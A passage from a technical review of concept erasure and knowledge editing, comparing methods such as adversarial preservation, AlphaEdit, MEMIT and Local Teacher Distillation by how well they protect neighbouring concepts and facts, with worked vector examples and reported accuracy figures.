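n and n′ are the noise that the original and changed models predict, as in the earlier formula for erasure, and c is the concept just found. The researchers first let the search move freely through the space of word vectors, but it soon drifted to meaningless backgrounds in the target's colors. Restricting it to real words kept it on recognizable concepts related to the target.

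In an experiment that erased garbage trucks, protecting "road" throughout prevented more damage than protecting an empty prompt, and protecting whichever concept was most affected at the time prevented the most. The experiment did not test a randomly chosen concept, so it shows that protecting a related concept works better than protecting an empty prompt, but not that it works better than protecting an arbitrary object.

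In the test described earlier, where a generator unlearns five of ten easily recognized classes at once, adversarial preservation kept accuracy on the remaining classes at 79.9%, compared with 56.1% for ESD. It also erased the targets from more of the pictures (96.1% compared with 88.9%). AGE, the later method that also searches for a better replacement, kept accuracy on the remaining classes at 95.6%. The choice of replacement may therefore matter as much as the choice of which concept to protect.

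Adversarial preservation, like the trial step, measures change directly instead of relying on similarity, so it could in principle find a fragile concept that has nothing in common with the target. Its success supports protecting whichever concepts are most affected, but it supports forecasting damage from similarity only to the extent that the search keeps finding close neighbors.

### Steering edits away from stored knowledge

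The knowledge editor *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects existing facts without forecasting which ones are at risk. It collects the keys of 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia and finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component. It then projects every edit onto those directions. If the sampled keys had no component there at all, the edited layer's output for them would not change.

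For a single edit, the algebra is the same as for ROME, with the projection matrix P in place of C⁻¹. Compared with the change at the edited key k*, another key k receives the share

s(k) = (kᵀPk*) / (k*ᵀPk*)

ROME's whitening reduces an edit's effect along commonly used directions, and the projection removes it entirely. Suppose the sampled keys use only the first two of three directions, and the edited key is (3, 0, 1). A fact with key (3, 0, 0) has a cosine of 0.95 with the edited key but receives none of the edit. A fact with key (0, 3, 1) has a cosine of 0.1 but receives all of it, because its key has the same component as the edited key in the third direction, which the sample doesn't use.

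A neighbor outside the sample is therefore safe only if its key lies in directions that the sampled facts use. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B and tested it on related facts that should not have changed. With the projection, the model preferred the true answer to the edit's false one for 67.9% of these facts, down from 89.5% before editing. With MEMIT alone, the figure fell to 51.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The projection prevented about 43% of MEMIT's loss, but the remaining loss of 22 points is large for a method designed to preserve existing knowledge.

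The projection also has trouble separating facts about the same subject. In Dahal and colleagues' tests, every retained fact shares its subject with a forgotten one, and AlphaEdit lowered the preservation score from 0.728 to 0.514 in Llama-3-8B and from 0.653 to 0.369 in Mistral-7B. As with ROME, two facts about Einstein have almost the same key, so a projection that blocked the edit for one would also block it for the other.

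*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed the losses on related facts in all three of the original models. Results for newer models varied widely. After 2,000 edits, Qwen2.5-3B had learned almost all of the new facts, and its score on related facts had fallen only from 84% to 80%. Gemma-2-2B's score fell from 86% to 55%, though fewer than half of its edits worked. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that an extra normalization step in Gemma, which rescales the edited layer's output, breaks the method's assumptions.

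In the longer test, all four models scored about 50% on both the edits and related facts after 5,000 edits. The researchers suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions. That explanation doesn't fit GPT-J, which recovered to 98% on the edits and 62% on related facts by 10,000 edits. The researchers couldn't rule out a fault in the evaluation.

AlphaEdit computes its projection once and uses it for every edit, so the protected sample is not specific to any target. To test the forecast, one could add the keys of a target's predicted neighbors to the sample and compare the result with adding the same number of random keys.

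### The cost of guarding close neighbors

Adding a very close neighbor to AlphaEdit's sample would make the target hard to change. Suppose the neighbor's key is (1, 0) and the target's is (0.98, 0.2). An edit that must not affect the neighbor can use only the target's second component, 0.2, so it has to be about five times as large to change the target equally. Without this protection, a third fact with key (0, 1) would change by about 20% as much as the target. With it, that fact changes by about 500% as much, so protecting one neighbor moves the damage to another fact and increases it. An editor that penalizes large changes, as AlphaEdit does, would instead leave the target partly unchanged.

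The weaker resistance to adversarial prompts in *What Should LLMs Forget* may have a similar cause, since a model that keeps training on facts close to the target also retains some of the material an attacker can use to reconstruct the target. The same effect may also appear in the anchor experiment, where forgetting on multi-step questions rose from 0.223 to 0.355 when Dahal and colleagues replaced 80% of the anchors. They attribute the rise to weaker anchoring. For image generators, the limit proposed by Wang and colleagues also implies that a model cannot perfectly erase one concept and perfectly preserve another where the two overlap.

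Some of the cost still comes from the method. When Dolgova and Stich deleted 90% of the couches, only 50 remained to protect. Accuracies were, in percent:

| Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained pictures only | 92.0 | 60.2 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 75.6 | 11.4 |
| Random labeling | 68.0 | 46.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 32.4 | 24.8 |
| Retraining | 98.8 | 17.2 |

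Among the methods that need less compute than retraining, fine-tuning protected the retained couches best, but the model could still recognize most of the deleted ones. Local Teacher Distillation made the model forget more of the deleted couches than retraining did, and the model also lost about a quarter of the retained ones. Retraining did well on both, so the two goals were compatible here. But the retrained model probably memorized the 50 retained pictures, because it recognized only 17.8% of new couches. Another method could also score well by memorizing its protected examples, so a good score on them doesn't show that the rest of the concept is protected.
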